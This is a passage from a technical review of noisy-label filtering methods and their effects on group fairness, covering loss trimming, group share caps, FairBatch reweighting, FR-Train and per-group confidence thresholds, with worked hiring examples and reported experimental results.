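| Adult | one group | 0.095 → 0.144 | 0.127 → 0.105 |
| Synthetic | either group | 0.557 → 0.424 | 0.400 → 0.380 |
| Synthetic | one group | 0.405 → 0.315 | 0.300 → 0.287 |

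Trimming narrowed seven of the twelve gaps, mostly by much more than the variation between runs. It widened the other five, but only one increase was clearly larger than that variation, in the equalized odds gap on Adult when the flips fell on one group. Flips in one group most closely match label bias, and in that setting trimming narrowed five of the six gaps. But it still left an equalized odds gap of 0.573 on COMPAS, more than four times the gap from plain training when the flips could fall on either group.

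### When trimming widens a gap

If the filter deletes exactly as many examples as there are wrong labels, then for every correctly labeled example it deletes, one mislabeled example stays in the data. The effect on a group then depends on which correctly labeled examples that group loses.

Suppose a group has P recorded positives and N recorded negatives, and some of the negatives are wrong. The filter deletes k of the wrong negatives and, by mistake, m correct positives. The group's recorded share of positives rises towards the truth only if

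$$\frac{m}{k} < \frac{P}{N}$$

For group B in the hiring records, P is 120 and N is 180, so the filter must make fewer than two mistakes for every three wrong labels it catches. If it deletes 30 of B's examples, at least 19 must be wrong labels. Suppose instead that only 30 of the 300 B applicants have a positive label. The filter must then make fewer than one mistake for every nine wrong labels it catches, so at least 28 of the 30 deletions must be right. Models also tend to fit rare positives worst, which makes mistakes more likely where they do the most damage.

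So trimming should narrow a gap when the wrong labels caused most of it and still stand out from the correct ones. That fits the one-group flips on COMPAS, where plain training had a gap of 0.668 and removing even some of the flips helped. Trimming should widen a gap when the errors are spread fairly evenly and one combination of group and label is small and hard to fit, as in the other COMPAS experiment. The synthetic data fit this account less well, because the equalized odds gap narrowed a lot even when the flips could fall on either group. Perhaps those flips still affected one group more, since Roh and colleagues chose them to do damage rather than at random. Their tables include no model trained on unflipped labels, so we cannot tell from them how much of each gap the flips caused.

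### Comparing losses between labels

If correct examples of a rare kind have high losses, one possible remedy is to compare losses only among examples that have the same recorded label. Gui, Wang and Tian (2021) give a theoretical reason for doing this in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*. They assume that the features determine the true class and that the chance of an error depends only on that class. Let $T_{ij}$ be the probability that annotators record class i as class j. For each example, a network that fits such data ideally gives each label the probability that annotators would choose it. An example of class j that is recorded correctly then has loss $-\ln T_{jj}$, and an example of class i wrongly recorded as j has loss $-\ln T_{ij}$.

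Their theorem follows almost at once. If $T_{jj}$ is larger than every other entry in its row and column, then among examples recorded as j, the correct ones always have a lower loss than the wrong ones. The theorem does not cover examples with different recorded labels, and with three classes, a wrong label in one class can have a lower loss than a correct label in another. Suppose annotators recognise class 1 only 40% of the time, splitting the rest evenly between the other two classes, and mistake class 2 for class 3 45% of the time. A correct label in class 1 then has a loss of 0.92, while an example of class 2 wrongly recorded as class 3 has a loss of 0.80. A filter that ranks all the examples together would delete the correct one first.

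With yes-or-no labels, this cannot happen to an ideal network. If fewer than half of the labels in each class are wrong, the network gives every correct label a probability above one half and every wrong label a probability below it. This also holds when the groups have different error rates, as long as group membership is an input to the network and every rate is below one half. So in this setting, label bias alone does not cause a group-blind filter to make mistakes. The damage comes from deleting too many examples, as in the hiring records with τ at 0.9, or from an imperfect model.

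Gui and colleagues also calculate how far short it can fall. The order among examples recorded as j is safe if the network's probabilities are all within ε of the ideal ones and

$$\epsilon < \tfrac{1}{2}\,(T_{jj} - T_{ij})$$

In the hiring records, the limit is 0.5 for group A and 0.4 for group B, where a fifth of the qualified applicants have the wrong label. If the manager had marked down 40% of them, B's limit would be 0.3. Mislabelling therefore leaves less room for a poor fit in the wronged group, and the model is likely to fit a small group worse to begin with. The model gave the qualified applicant with the unusual career a probability of 0.25 when the ideal was 0.8, which is well outside the limit. When Gui and colleagues trained on only a quarter, a half or three quarters of an image dataset, the losses of correct and wrong labels were closer together and more wrong labels got through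 the filter. They varied the size of the whole dataset, but a group with few examples plausibly has the same problem.

They measured the gain from class-by-class selection on the photographs in CIFAR-10. In one setting, they gave some images in five of the ten classes the label of a similar class, for example recording trucks as cars. Typical losses then differed too much between classes to be comparable. With 20% of the labels in those five classes wrong, selecting within each recorded class cut the share of wrong labels in the kept data from 2.9% to 0.6%. With 40% wrong, the share fell from 8.0% to 5.0%. When every class had the same error rate, selecting within classes made almost no difference.

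These gains depend on knowing each class's error rate, which Gui and colleagues assumed. In the hiring records, all the errors are among the recorded negatives. A user who knows only that 3% of all labels are wrong might delete 3% of each class, or 14 of the 470 recorded positives and 16 of the 530 recorded negatives. All 14 positives would be correctly labeled and from group B, whose positives have a loss of 0.22, compared with zero for group A's. B's recorded share of positives would then fall from 40% to 39%, whereas ordinary trimming with the same number of deletions would raise it to 44%. Selecting within classes avoids ranking examples with a rare label against those with a common one, but it still ranks a small group's examples against those of a larger group with the same label.

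### Rare diseases in medical images

More recent work with larger networks confirms that filters which keep low-loss examples can remove whole categories. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, compared ten methods, including Co-teaching, on seven medical datasets. Co-teaching trains two networks side by side, each on the examples that have low loss under the other. The user sets the share of examples to keep based on the known error rate.

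In one experiment on DermaMNIST, a set of about 10,000 images of seven kinds of skin lesion, about 20% of the training labels were replaced with plausible wrong ones suggested by another network. Co-teaching kept nearly all the correctly labelled images of the most common kind. Early in training, it discarded every correctly labelled image of two rare kinds, and its accuracy on both was zero. Correct labels for those two kinds had higher losses than most of the wrong labels in the dataset. Co-teaching's overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 80% for plain training on the unfiltered data.

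With half of the labels wrong, Co-teaching had higher overall accuracy than plain training (66% against 55%), but it still did worse on most classes other than the most common one.

Rare lesions may simply be harder to recognise, so DermaMNIST alone cannot show that the small number of images caused the problem. Ma and colleagues therefore took a roughly balanced set of tissue images and removed images until the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest. With 20% of the labels wrong, Co-teaching beat plain training in every class of the balanced set. In the imbalanced set, it still had higher overall accuracy than plain training (88% against 83%) but did worse on the small classes. A method that keeps every image but limits how closely the network fits wrong labels beat plain training in every class of the imbalanced set.

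Filters did no better on errors made by people. In DRTiD, a set of retinal photographs, community health workers labelled the training images and experts agreed on the labels for testing. Co-teaching reached 38% accuracy, compared with 46% for plain training, and failed completely on the last two of the five grades of disease severity. Ma and colleagues modified DISC, another selection method, to use a different confidence threshold for each class, and its accuracy on DRTiD rose from 45% to 57%. They also made two other changes, so the thresholds may account for only part of the gain.

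Deleting a demographic group may do less harm than deleting a rare class. A model can't learn to recognize a disease if the filter deletes every example of it. But if the filter deletes every qualified applicant from group B, the model can still learn what qualification looks like from group A, which may be enough if the same features matter in both groups. Ceccon and colleagues found that removing an entire disadvantaged group changed little on most of their datasets. For demographic groups, as for the medical images, too few examples lead to high losses and so to deletion, but accuracy may not fall to zero as it did there.

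### Which scores keep minority examples

In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) address groups more directly. A coreset is a part of a dataset chosen to reduce the computation needed for training. They planted no label errors, so their results don't separate the effect of selection on correct examples from its effect on naturally mislabelled ones. They used ten datasets in which most examples follow a misleading pattern and a minority break it. In Waterbirds, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water, and the minority are waterbirds on land and land birds on water. In Celeb-A, the task is to recognise blond hair, and most blond people in the photographs are women.

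Dharmasiri and colleagues compared five ways of scoring examples. One, EL2N, measures the distance between a trained model's predicted probabilities and the recorded label. It is closely related to the loss, so keeping the examples with the lowest EL2N is much like trimming. EL2N and a score based on the model's uncertainty picked out minority examples far better than chance, so a rule that keeps the easiest examples tends to lose them. In the UrbanCars dataset, city and country cars appear next to city or country objects, which match the car in 95% of cases. If both kinds of object are equally common, the bias levels reported for subsets of 10% imply that about 4% of a random subset breaks this pattern, compared with about 23% of the subset with the highest EL2N scores and practically none of the subset with the lowest.

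Two other scores use features from a pretrained network to measure how far an image or text lies from typical ones. On several of the more realistic datasets, these scores hardly distinguished minority examples from the rest, so selecting by them barely changed the balance between groups. They may still be poor filters for label errors. One doesn't use the labels, so it would score an example the same whether its label was right or wrong. The other measures the distance to the centre of the recorded class, so it could in principle detect errors, but Dharmasiri and colleagues did not test that.

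They judged the finished models by worst-group accuracy, which is a model's lowest accuracy on any group. The classes are as evenly balanced in every subset as the data allow, so a shortage of one class does not explain the differences.

| Dataset and share kept | Random examples | Lowest EL2N | Highest EL2N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 60% | 67.3% | 26.5% | 73.2% |
| Waterbirds, 40% | 58.2% | 30.2% | 74.6% |
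| MetaShift (cats and dogs), 60% | 75.4% | 67.5% | 70.8% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs), 40% | 73.8% | 58.6% | 78.5% |
| Celeb-A, 60% | 73.3% | 71.7% | 61.1% |
| Celeb-A, 40% | 58.9% | 79.0% | 38.3% |

Keeping the 60% of examples with the lowest scores gave a worse result than keeping a random 60% on nine of the ten datasets, and the same result on the tenth. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell by 41 points, while average accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 94.9%. Most filters would remove much less data than this (one meant to remove 10% of the labels keeps 90% of the data), so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

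The pattern reverses at 40% on Celeb-A, where the groups are men and women. Keeping the easiest examples raised worst-group accuracy by 20 points, but average accuracy fell from 93.4% to 88.0%. The smallest group, blond men, makes up less than 1% of the images, so nearly all of that fall must have come from larger groups. Chance may also have played a part, since the amount of data can't explain the worst-group accuracy for random subsets of Celeb-A, which was 73% with 60% of the data, 59% with 40% and 76% with 10%.

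A more balanced subset did not reliably produce a less biased model. Keeping the examples with the highest EL2N scores gave the most balanced subsets. With 40% of the data kept, this method beat random selection on six datasets, tied on one and lost on three. With only 10% of MetaShift kept, it gave a worst-group accuracy of 11%, compared with 59% for random selection. Difficult examples include mislabelled and unusual ones as well as members of the minority, so reversing the trimming rule to protect a minority would also keep the errors that a filter is supposed to remove.

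Dharmasiri and colleagues separated the effect of group balance from that of example difficulty by holding the number of examples from each group constant and changing only which ones they kept. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, keeping the hardest examples from every group gave similar or lower worst-group accuracy than keeping random ones. This result is relevant to Roh and colleagues' trimming-based algorithm, which limits each group's share of the kept data.

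## Experiments with planted errors: limits on each group's share of the kept data

Trimming can delete too many correct examples from a small group. To address this, Roh and colleagues built a fairness-constrained filter that limits how far trimming can change the groups' shares of the data. Like ordinary trimming, it favors examples with low loss, but it also caps each group's share of the kept examples with a given recorded label. The caps change during training, and training gives extra weight to any group that ends up below its cap.

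### How the filter chooses

Let $S$ be the kept examples, $S_y$ those with recorded label $y$, and $S_{y,g}$ those with label $y$ from group $g$. The filter looks for the set with the smallest total loss that satisfies

$$|S| \le \tau n \qquad\text{and}\qquad |S_{y,g}| \le \lambda_{y,g}\,|S_y|$$

where τ is again the share of the data to keep, n is the number of examples and λ is the cap. For each label, the groups' caps add up to 1. If group A's cap among applicants recorded as qualified is 0.75, group B's is 0.25.

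Taken literally, this formulation has two flaws. Losses are never negative, so the smallest total loss comes from keeping no examples. And because the caps add up to 1, no group can fall below its cap unless another exceeds its own, so the caps fix each group's share exactly. Roh and colleagues chose upper limits so that a solution would exist even if a group had no examples with some label. But in that case, the caps would usually force the filter to delete every example with that label.

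The version they actually solve avoids both flaws. It is a knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items into a bag of limited capacity. The value of an example is the highest loss in the dataset minus its own loss, so keeping examples now pays. Each item in a knapsack also needs a positive size, so they add 1 to every example's contribution to each cap. This adds $|S|$ to the left-hand side, and they set the capacity on the right to τn:

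$$|S_{y,g}| - \lambda_{y,g}\,|S_y| + |S| \le \tau n$$

Moving $|S|$ to the right-hand side shows that a group may now exceed its cap, but only by $\tau n - |S|$, the unused part of the size limit. If the filter keeps as many examples as allowed, no group can exceed its cap.

With two labels and two groups, there are four caps and a size limit, which makes this a multidimensional knapsack problem. Such problems are NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Roh and colleagues conclude that theirs is NP-hard too, but this doesn't follow, because a special case can be easier than the general problem. Here, all examples with the same label and group count equally toward the limits, so the best solution always keeps the ones with the lowest losses. The only remaining choice is how many examples to keep from each of the four combinations of label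 and group, and the number of possibilities grows only as a fixed power of n.

They instead use a greedy algorithm that goes through the examples from lowest to highest loss and keeps each one unless it would break a limit. This works only with the looser caps, because the first example it keeps makes up 100% of the kept examples with its label, which the original caps would forbid.

The whole procedure runs inside a single training run:

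1. Train on all the data for 100 epochs, or passes through the data.
2. Compute every example's loss and select examples with the greedy algorithm.
3. Weight each combination of label and group by $\lambda_{y,g}|S_y| / |S_{y,g}|$, so that it counts as much as if it filled its cap exactly, and train for one epoch.
4. Compare the groups' losses on the kept data and raise the caps of the group that the model fits worse.
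5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until training ends.

### Fixed shares when errors fall on one group

Suppose 100 applicants have the recorded label "unqualified". Of these, 70 belong to the majority, with 8 wrong labels, and 30 to the minority, with 12 wrong labels. The filter has to keep 80. A perfect filter keeps the 62 correct majority examples and the 18 correct minority ones. If the groups' shares of the kept data are capped at their original 70% and 30%, the filter has to keep 56 majority examples and 24 minority ones. Even if the losses separate right from wrong labels perfectly, it must delete 6 correctly labeled majority examples and keep 6 mislabeled minority ones. A quarter of the minority's kept labels are then wrong, compared with none of the majority's.

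The filter could remove those six errors by keeping fewer than 80 examples. But with only 18 minority examples left, the caps allow only 42 majority ones, so the filter would also have to discard 20 correct majority examples. If a fifth of each group's labels were wrong, a perfect filter would meet the caps, because it would keep exactly 56 majority and 24 minority examples. Fixed shares make errors harder to remove when the errors are concentrated in one group, and label bias usually concentrates them.

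With the looser caps, the result depends on the order of the losses. Suppose the 100 applicants are the whole dataset. If the correct examples from both groups are evenly mixed at the low-loss end, the greedy algorithm keeps 57 majority and 19 minority examples before nothing else fits. It has deleted five correct majority examples and kept one wrong minority example, which is better than exact shares would allow. If the model instead fits every correct majority example better than any minority example, the algorithm takes 61 majority examples before a cap stops it. It then takes two minority examples and can add no more, because each further example uses up some of the slack that the majority's excess depends on. The majority now makes up 97% of the kept data under a cap of 70%, although keeping 57 majority and 19 minority examples would have satisfied the same limits. The weights in step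 3 would count each of the two minority examples more than nine times, so a single unusual example could have a large effect.

Caps are more useful when the user deletes too much. In the hiring records, group B makes up 34% of the applicants marked as unqualified. Suppose the caps match the original shares and the filter uses its full size limit. With τ at 0.97, ordinary trimming deletes exactly the 30 wrong labels, but the capped filter can delete only about 10 of them. Its other 20 deletions are correctly labelled unqualified applicants from group A.

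With τ at 0.9, ordinary trimming leaves only 25% of group B's records positive. The capped filter deletes the 30 records with wrong labels, along with about 59 unqualified applicants from group A and about 11 qualified applicants, mostly from group A. About 44% of group B's remaining records are then positive, which is closer to the true 50% than the unfiltered 40%. In this example, caps hinder a well-tuned filter but protect group B when the filter is badly tuned.

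Roh and colleagues gave their filter the true τ in every experiment, but users of real data rarely know it. Roh and colleagues suggest estimating τ by cross-validation, which compares different values on held-out data, but ordinary held-out data would contain the same kinds of label error.

### Moving the caps

The rule for moving the caps comes from *FairBatch* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020), which deletes no data but changes how often each group appears in the small batches a model learns from. Drawing a group more often has, on average, the same effect as giving its examples more weight. For equal opportunity with two groups, a single number λ sets how often training draws a positive example from the first group rather than the second. After each epoch, λ rises by a small step α if the model does worse on the first group's positives, and otherwise falls by α.

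For suitable losses, they prove that the gap has a single minimum as λ varies, and that the rule approaches the best value λ* steadily:

$$|\lambda^{(t)} - \lambda^*| \le \max\{|\lambda^{(0)} - \lambda^*| - t\alpha,\ \alpha\}$$

If λ starts 0.1 away from the best value and α is 0.001, λ is within one step of that value after 99 updates. The proof assumes that the model finishes training between updates. It doesn't cover equalized odds or demographic parity, which need two λs instead of one. Roh and colleagues also have no convergence guarantee for the filter that combines this rule with trimming.

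FairBatch worked well without planted errors. On COMPAS, it cut the equal opportunity gap from 0.239 to 0.022 while accuracy stayed at 0.681. Reducing the demographic parity gap lowered accuracy. On Adult, that gap fell from 0.125 to 0.010 and accuracy fell from 0.845 to 0.823, and on a synthetic dataset accuracy fell by nine points. The much simpler approach of cutting the larger group to the size of the smaller one barely changed either gap on Adult. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) likewise found that sampling groups in equal numbers does not necessarily make a model fairer than uniform sampling. The adjustment therefore needs to depend on the model's measured gap, since equal group sizes do not reliably reduce it.

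However, FairBatch and the filter both measure that gap on recorded labels. In the example with 100 applicants, caps of 70% and 30% left six wrong labels among the minority's 24. If each correct label has a loss of 0.2 and each wrong one a loss of 1.6, the average loss is 0.55 for the minority and 0.2 for the majority, so the rule raises the minority's cap. Removing the errors would require lowering it to 22.5%. At 35%, the kept data contain 28 minority examples, 10 of them mislabeled, and the average loss is 0.7, so the cap rises again. It stops rising only when the model has learned the minority's labels, including the wrong ones, as well as the majority's.

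If the filter somehow reached 22.5%, the groups' losses would be equal and the caps would stay there. But if the minority's correct examples were slightly harder to fit, its cap would rise and let wrong labels back in. The rule suits a group whose losses are high because it has few examples, since extra weight helps the model learn it, but when losses are high because the labels are wrong, extra weight teaches the model the errors.

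The rule works better on positive labels. If a manager wrongly rejects some qualified applicants from group B, the remaining positive labels are all correct, but there are too few of them. The model gives the applicants with these labels low scores, so the rule raises their weight, which counteracts the bias much as Blum and Stangl's reweighting does. Whether the good effect on the positives outweighs the bad effect on the negatives depends on the data.

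### Results on flipped labels

Roh and colleagues tested the filter in the same experiments as ordinary trimming, with 10% of the training labels flipped and five runs of each. The table shows the equalized odds gap for four methods, followed by the accuracy of plain training and of the capped filter.

| Dataset | Where the flips fell | Trimming | FairBatch | Trimming, then FairBatch | Capped filter | Accuracy, plain → capped |
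|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | either group | 0.424 | 0.051 | 0.199 | 0.064 | 0.665 → 0.727 |
| Synthetic | one group | 0.315 | 0.072 | 0.108 | 0.040 | 0.600 → 0.726 |
| COMPAS | either group | 0.145 | 0.083 | 0.064 | 0.044 | 0.503 → 0.521 |
| COMPAS | one group | 0.573 | 0.093 | 0.315 | 0.084 | 0.513 → 0.545 |
| Adult | either group | 0.087 | 0.022 | 0.047 | 0.029 | 0.746 → 0.771 |
| Adult | one group | 0.144 | 0.086 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.748 → 0.761 |

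The capped filter left a smaller gap than trimming in all six rows and in all six comparisons of demographic parity. This held despite the runaway caps in the example above, even when the flips fell on one group.

Much of the improvement came from FairBatch, which deletes no examples. Used alone, it had a smaller gap than the capped filter in four of the twelve comparisons. Deletion improved accuracy. For example, on the synthetic data with flips in one group, FairBatch trained for demographic parity had an accuracy of 0.526, worse than plain training, while the capped filter had an accuracy of 0.720.

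The COMPAS figures call for more caution because, with flips in either group, trimming (0.536) and the capped filter (0.521) both have accuracies close to chance. In the *FairBatch* experiments, a logistic regression trained on unflipped COMPAS data, with the same number of people and the same preparation, scored 0.681. The flips had therefore lowered accuracy by about 18 points, and the capped filter recovered two of them.

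Even those two points are uncertain. The test set was a fifth of COMPAS, or about 1,056 people, which gives each accuracy a margin of error of about three points. The gaps are measured on smaller subgroups, so their margins are wider. The spread between seeds doesn't reflect this uncertainty. The capped filter's results on COMPAS with flips in either group were identical to three decimals in all five runs, so the runs probably shared the same flips and test set.

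Adult has a similar but less obvious problem. About 75% of the people in it have low incomes, so a model that predicts a low income for everyone is about 75% accurate. Plain training on the flipped labels did no better than that, and the capped filter was only one to three points better.

*Fair-OBNC* (2024) points out that random classifiers satisfy demographic parity. In one *FairNVT* (2026) experiment, smaller training batches lowered accuracy and narrowed the gaps between age groups, probably because the predictions had moved closer to random guessing. But a model with low accuracy can still have a large gap. When one group's labels in COMPAS were flipped, plain training had an accuracy of 0.513 and a gap of 0.668. The capped filter reduced the gap to 0.084 with slightly better accuracy, so it removed a real disparity, though the model was still nearly useless.

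The synthetic data therefore provide the best evidence that the filter can narrow a gap and raise accuracy at the same time. They have only two features besides group membership, and Roh and colleagues designed them so that group and label are related.

None of these results give accuracy by group, so they do not show whether the majority gained or lost.

### Caps or weights

The filter changes ordinary trimming by capping selection and applying weights during training. Roh and colleagues removed each change in turn and tested the filter with labels flipped in one group or the other. The table gives the equalized odds gap, with accuracy in brackets.

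| | Synthetic | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Trimming only | 0.424 (0.716) | 0.145 (0.536) |
| Trimming with caps | 0.233 (0.727) | 0.152 (0.531) |
| Trimming with weights | 0.070 (0.718) | 0.110 (0.520) |
| Both | 0.064 (0.727) | 0.044 (0.521) |

On the synthetic data, most of the reduction in the gap came from the weights, which lowered it from 0.424 to 0.070 without any caps. Adding caps lowered it only to 0.064, a difference about as large as the spread between runs, but raised accuracy by about a point. For demographic parity, the weights alone reduced the gap from 0.380 to 0.036, and the caps alone only to 0.251.

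On COMPAS, neither change alone reduced the equalized odds gap much, but together they cut it by more than two thirds. Roh and colleagues conclude that both are necessary. One dataset is weak evidence for that conclusion, especially when the models' accuracy is so close to guessing.

Trimming with weights also does much better than trimming followed by FairBatch, which left a gap of 0.199 on the synthetic data. Both combine the same two methods, but trimming with weights alternates between them. This probably helps because a model that already gives more weight to a badly served group fits that group's correct examples better, so the next round of trimming deletes fewer of them. If trimming comes first, FairBatch can only reweight the examples that are left. Two other variants added a fairness penalty during trimming and then applied a second fairness method. They also left larger gaps on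 the synthetic data than the capped filter.

This suggests that adjusting the training weights while filtering matters more than the caps for protecting a small group from the filter. Dharmasiri and colleagues' results give another reason not to rely on caps, because two subsets with the same number of examples from each group could still produce quite different models.

### What a small trusted set adds

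The strongest competitor in these experiments, *FR-Train* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020), had an advantage over the capped filter because it used a small validation set with trusted labels. FR-Train trains a classifier alongside two other models, called discriminators. One tries to predict a person's group from the classifier's output. The other tries to tell training examples, paired with the classifier's predictions, from the validation set. Training pushes the classifier towards predictions that make both discriminators fail. FR-Train also uses the second discriminator's output to give suspicious training examples less weight, which is a softer form of filtering than removing them.

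On COMPAS with labels flipped in either group, FR-Train reached an accuracy of 0.620 with an equalized odds gap of 0.074. It used a validation set of about 380 people and recovered about 12 of the 18 lost points, while the capped filter recovered two. Roh and colleagues then repeated the test with worse validation labels.

| FR-Train's validation set | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|
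| Clean labels | 0.620 | 0.074 |
| 10% flipped, then cleaned by trimming | 0.531 | 0.087 |
| 10% flipped | 0.502 | 0.073 |

Without clean labels, FR-Train lost its whole lead over the capped filter. Its accuracy fell to that of a coin toss, but its fairness gap hardly changed, so the failure would not have been visible from the gap alone.

On the synthetic data and Adult, the trusted labels made less difference. On Adult with flips in either group, for example, FR-Train's accuracy was 0.779 and the capped filter's was 0.771, but the capped filter had the smaller gap.

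The original FR-Train experiments show that the trusted labels need not be perfect. Crowd workers saw the features of people in COMPAS and judged whether each would reoffend, and each validation label was the average of up to 11 answers. These labels were about as accurate as the predictions of a logistic regression trained on the true labels, which was right 66% of the time. FR-Train's accuracy was 0.670 with the crowd labels, compared with 0.674 with the true labels. In a later paper, a validation set with only 10% of its labels flipped did not work, though the training data also differed. A plausible explanation is that the crowd's mistakes were unrelated to the planted ones. The later validation set had the same kind of errors as the training data, so it could not be used to detect them.

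FR-Train's main result on COMPAS is also weaker than it first appears. Its accuracy averaged 0.653 over ten random seeds, while a reweighting method by Jiang and Nachum reached 0.671 without trusted labels. After 10% of the labels were flipped within one group, plain training on COMPAS scored 0.631 in the FR-Train paper but 0.513 in the later paper, which used a smaller version of the dataset and chose the group whose flips did the most damage. Because results differ this much between similar experiments, it is risky to quote any single accuracy figure as typical.

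The same paper is the only one in this line of work from which accuracy by group can be calculated, because it reports the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions for men and women on Adult. The planted errors were again in one group, and FR-Train's fairness target was demographic parity.

| FR-Train on Adult | Women (3,453) | Men (7,178) |
|---|---|---|
| People with a high income | 11% | 32% |
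| People predicted to have one | 17% | 14% |
| High earners recognised | 71% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 88% | 78% |

The model predicts a high income for similar shares of men and women, as demographic parity requires. But men in this dataset are almost three times as likely as women to have a high income, so the model recognises only about half as large a share of high-earning men as of high-earning women. Measured against the labels that the researchers treat as clean, this is a loss for men, the majority group. It results from choosing demographic parity, which suits groups with equal true rates.

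FR-Train was 78% accurate on men and 88% on women. An alternative that weighted examples using the trusted set and then added a fairness penalty was 72% accurate on men and 91% on women. The paper does not report accuracy by sex for plain training, so it does not show how much accuracy either group gained or lost from FR-Train.

### Methods since the capped filter

Caps on each group's share within a label control how the kept examples with that label are divided between groups, but they don't limit how many examples with that label the filter deletes. They would not have stopped Co-teaching from discarding the two rare kinds of skin lesion in the experiment by Ma and colleagues. *Debiased Sample Selection for Learning with Noisy Labels*, from 2026, addresses that problem by shifting the model's predictions towards an equal share for each class, so that selection treats classes more evenly.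 The method does not balance demographic groups.

Other researchers correct suspicious labels instead of deleting the examples. In the case with 100 applicants, this would move the 12 wronged minority applicants into the "qualified" class, so the group would lose no data and the filter would have no shares to balance. The risk is that each mistaken correction adds a wrong label, while a mistaken deletion only loses an example. *Fair-OBNC* takes fairness into account when it corrects labels. Averaged over 50 trials, it was about as fair as a resampling method called prevalence sampling, and it did clearly better on demographic parity when the noise rate was 10%. *GFLC* (2025) also corrects labels, using a graph of the training examples.

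The recent method closest to the capped filter is Fair-BADS, from *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which replaces the caps with a softer constraint. It learns a weight between 0 and 1 for every training example. For each group, it estimates a range of plausible models and example weights, then pulls these estimates towards a common centre to which every group contributes equally, whatever its size. Because no group's share is fixed, a group with many wrong labels can lose much of its weight, which the caps would not allow.

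Fair-BADS still requires the user to set a target for the average weight in advance, much as they would set τ. It also needs a small reference set whose labels do not depend on group membership, whereas the main advantage of the capped filter was that it needed no trusted data.

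## Experiments with planted errors: confidence thresholds adjusted for each group

Caps limit how many examples the filter can remove from each group, but the filter still uses a single model to flag examples that look wrong. In the hiring records, confident learning with one threshold for everyone missed all 30 wrong labels. In *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Zhang and colleagues keep the confident learning rule but train a separate model on each group.

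### Two models and a lowered threshold

The filter works on one batch of training data at a time:

1. Split the batch by group, and train model A on group A and model B on group B.
2. Score every example in the batch with both models, whichever group it comes from.
3. Compute each model's own threshold for each label.
4. Flag an example if either model, by the confident learning rule, assigns it a different label from the recorded one.
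5. Delete the flagged examples and train a third model, the one for actual use, on the rest.

Before any adjustment, model A's threshold for label $j$ is its average score for $j$ over all the examples recorded as $j$, from both groups:

$$t_j^A = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{n:\,\tilde y_n = j} p_A(j \mid x_n)$$

This solves the problem in the easiest version of the hiring records, where résumés show who is qualified. Model A gives every qualified applicant a score of 1, including those from group B, so its threshold for "qualified" is 1. Model B gives every qualified applicant 0.8, so its threshold is 0.8. Both models flag the 30 wronged applicants and no one else.

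Letting each model judge the other group assumes that features mean the same thing in both. Suppose every A applicant with a career break is unqualified, every B applicant with one is qualified, and all the labels are right. Model A will flag the B applicants with a break, model B will flag the A applicants with a break, and the filter will delete them all. (Decoupled confident learning, a related method, judges each group only with that group's own model.)

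Zhang and colleagues then lower the thresholds, because they worry that correct examples from a disadvantaged group have low scores. They replace each score $p$ with a truncated version that shrinks high scores most, and subtract a correction from the average:

$$\psi(p) = \ln\!\left(1 + p + \tfrac{p^2}{2}\right), \qquad \mu_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{n:\,\tilde y_n=j}\psi(p_n) - \frac{\nu\left(N + \nu\ln(2N)/N^2\right)}{N_s - \nu}$$

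Here $N$ is the number of examples. Nominally, $N_s$ is the number selected and $\nu$ is the variance of the scores, but in practice $N_s$ and $\nu$ are both settings to tune. If $N_s$ is 60% of $N$ and $\nu$ is 0.01, the correction is about 0.017. Suppose half of the applicants recorded as unqualified score 0.9 for that label and half score 0.5. The ordinary threshold is 0.70. Truncation changes 0.9 to 0.835 and 0.5 to 0.486, which average 0.660, and subtracting the correction gives a threshold of 0.64.

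Lowering the threshold for "unqualified" from 0.70 to 0.64 keeps some correctly labeled applicants in the data. Suppose an unqualified applicant, correctly recorded as such, scores 0.67 for "unqualified" and 0.33 for "qualified", and the threshold for "qualified" is only 0.30 because the model fits that class badly. Under the 0.70 threshold, the filter deletes him because he passes only the threshold for "qualified", which contradicts his recorded label. Once the threshold drops to 0.64, he passes both, and the filter keeps him because "unqualified" is the more probable label.

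But the lower threshold doesn't help the qualified applicant with the unusual career. The model gives "unqualified" a probability of 0.75 for her, which is above both the old threshold of 0.70 and the new one of 0.64. A similar applicant at 0.67 would be flagged only under the new threshold. With two labels, then, lower thresholds can keep a correct example from being flagged only if the model already favours its recorded label. They also flag more of the correct examples for which the model favours the wrong label, and a small group with unusual patterns is likely to have such examples.

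The theorem behind the correction doesn't hold as written, either. It bounds the distance between the truncated average and the true mean by an amount that is zero when the variance is zero. But if every score is 0.9, the variance is zero and the truncated average is 0.835. The filter can still work, since the user tunes the thresholds anyway, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that it will.

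### Results on four datasets

Zhang and colleagues tested the filter on four datasets. They grouped people by gender in Adult and Credit (credit-card defaults) and by race in COMPAS. In the fourth dataset, Law School, the task is to predict who passes the bar exam. They describe its groups as men and women, but the group sizes, 17,491 and 3,307, match the split between white and non-white students. In COMPAS and Credit, the group they treat as disadvantaged is the larger one.

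In the one-sided setting, 20% or 40% of the disadvantaged group's positives were relabeled as negative. In the symmetric setting, the same percentage of the privileged group's negatives was also relabeled as positive. Each experiment used small neural networks and was repeated with 10 random shuffles of the training data.

These percentages can mislead because they apply to groups of very different sizes. About 32% of the men and 11% of the women in Adult have high incomes, so 20% symmetric flips wrongly label roughly 4,200 low-income men as high-income and 330 high-income women as low-income. Together these flips change about 10% of all labels, mostly in favor of men, the majority group. One-sided flips change only the 330 women's labels, less than 1% of the total.

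The table gives the percentage of wrong predictions, followed by the equal opportunity gap, for the filter and three other methods. Reweighting and group peer loss, explained below, keep all the data.

| Dataset and flips | Confident learning | Reweighting | Group peer loss | Adjusted thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 20% symmetric | 22.61 / 0.17 | 18.89 / 0.17 | 23.50 / 0.18 | 15.75 / 0.12 |
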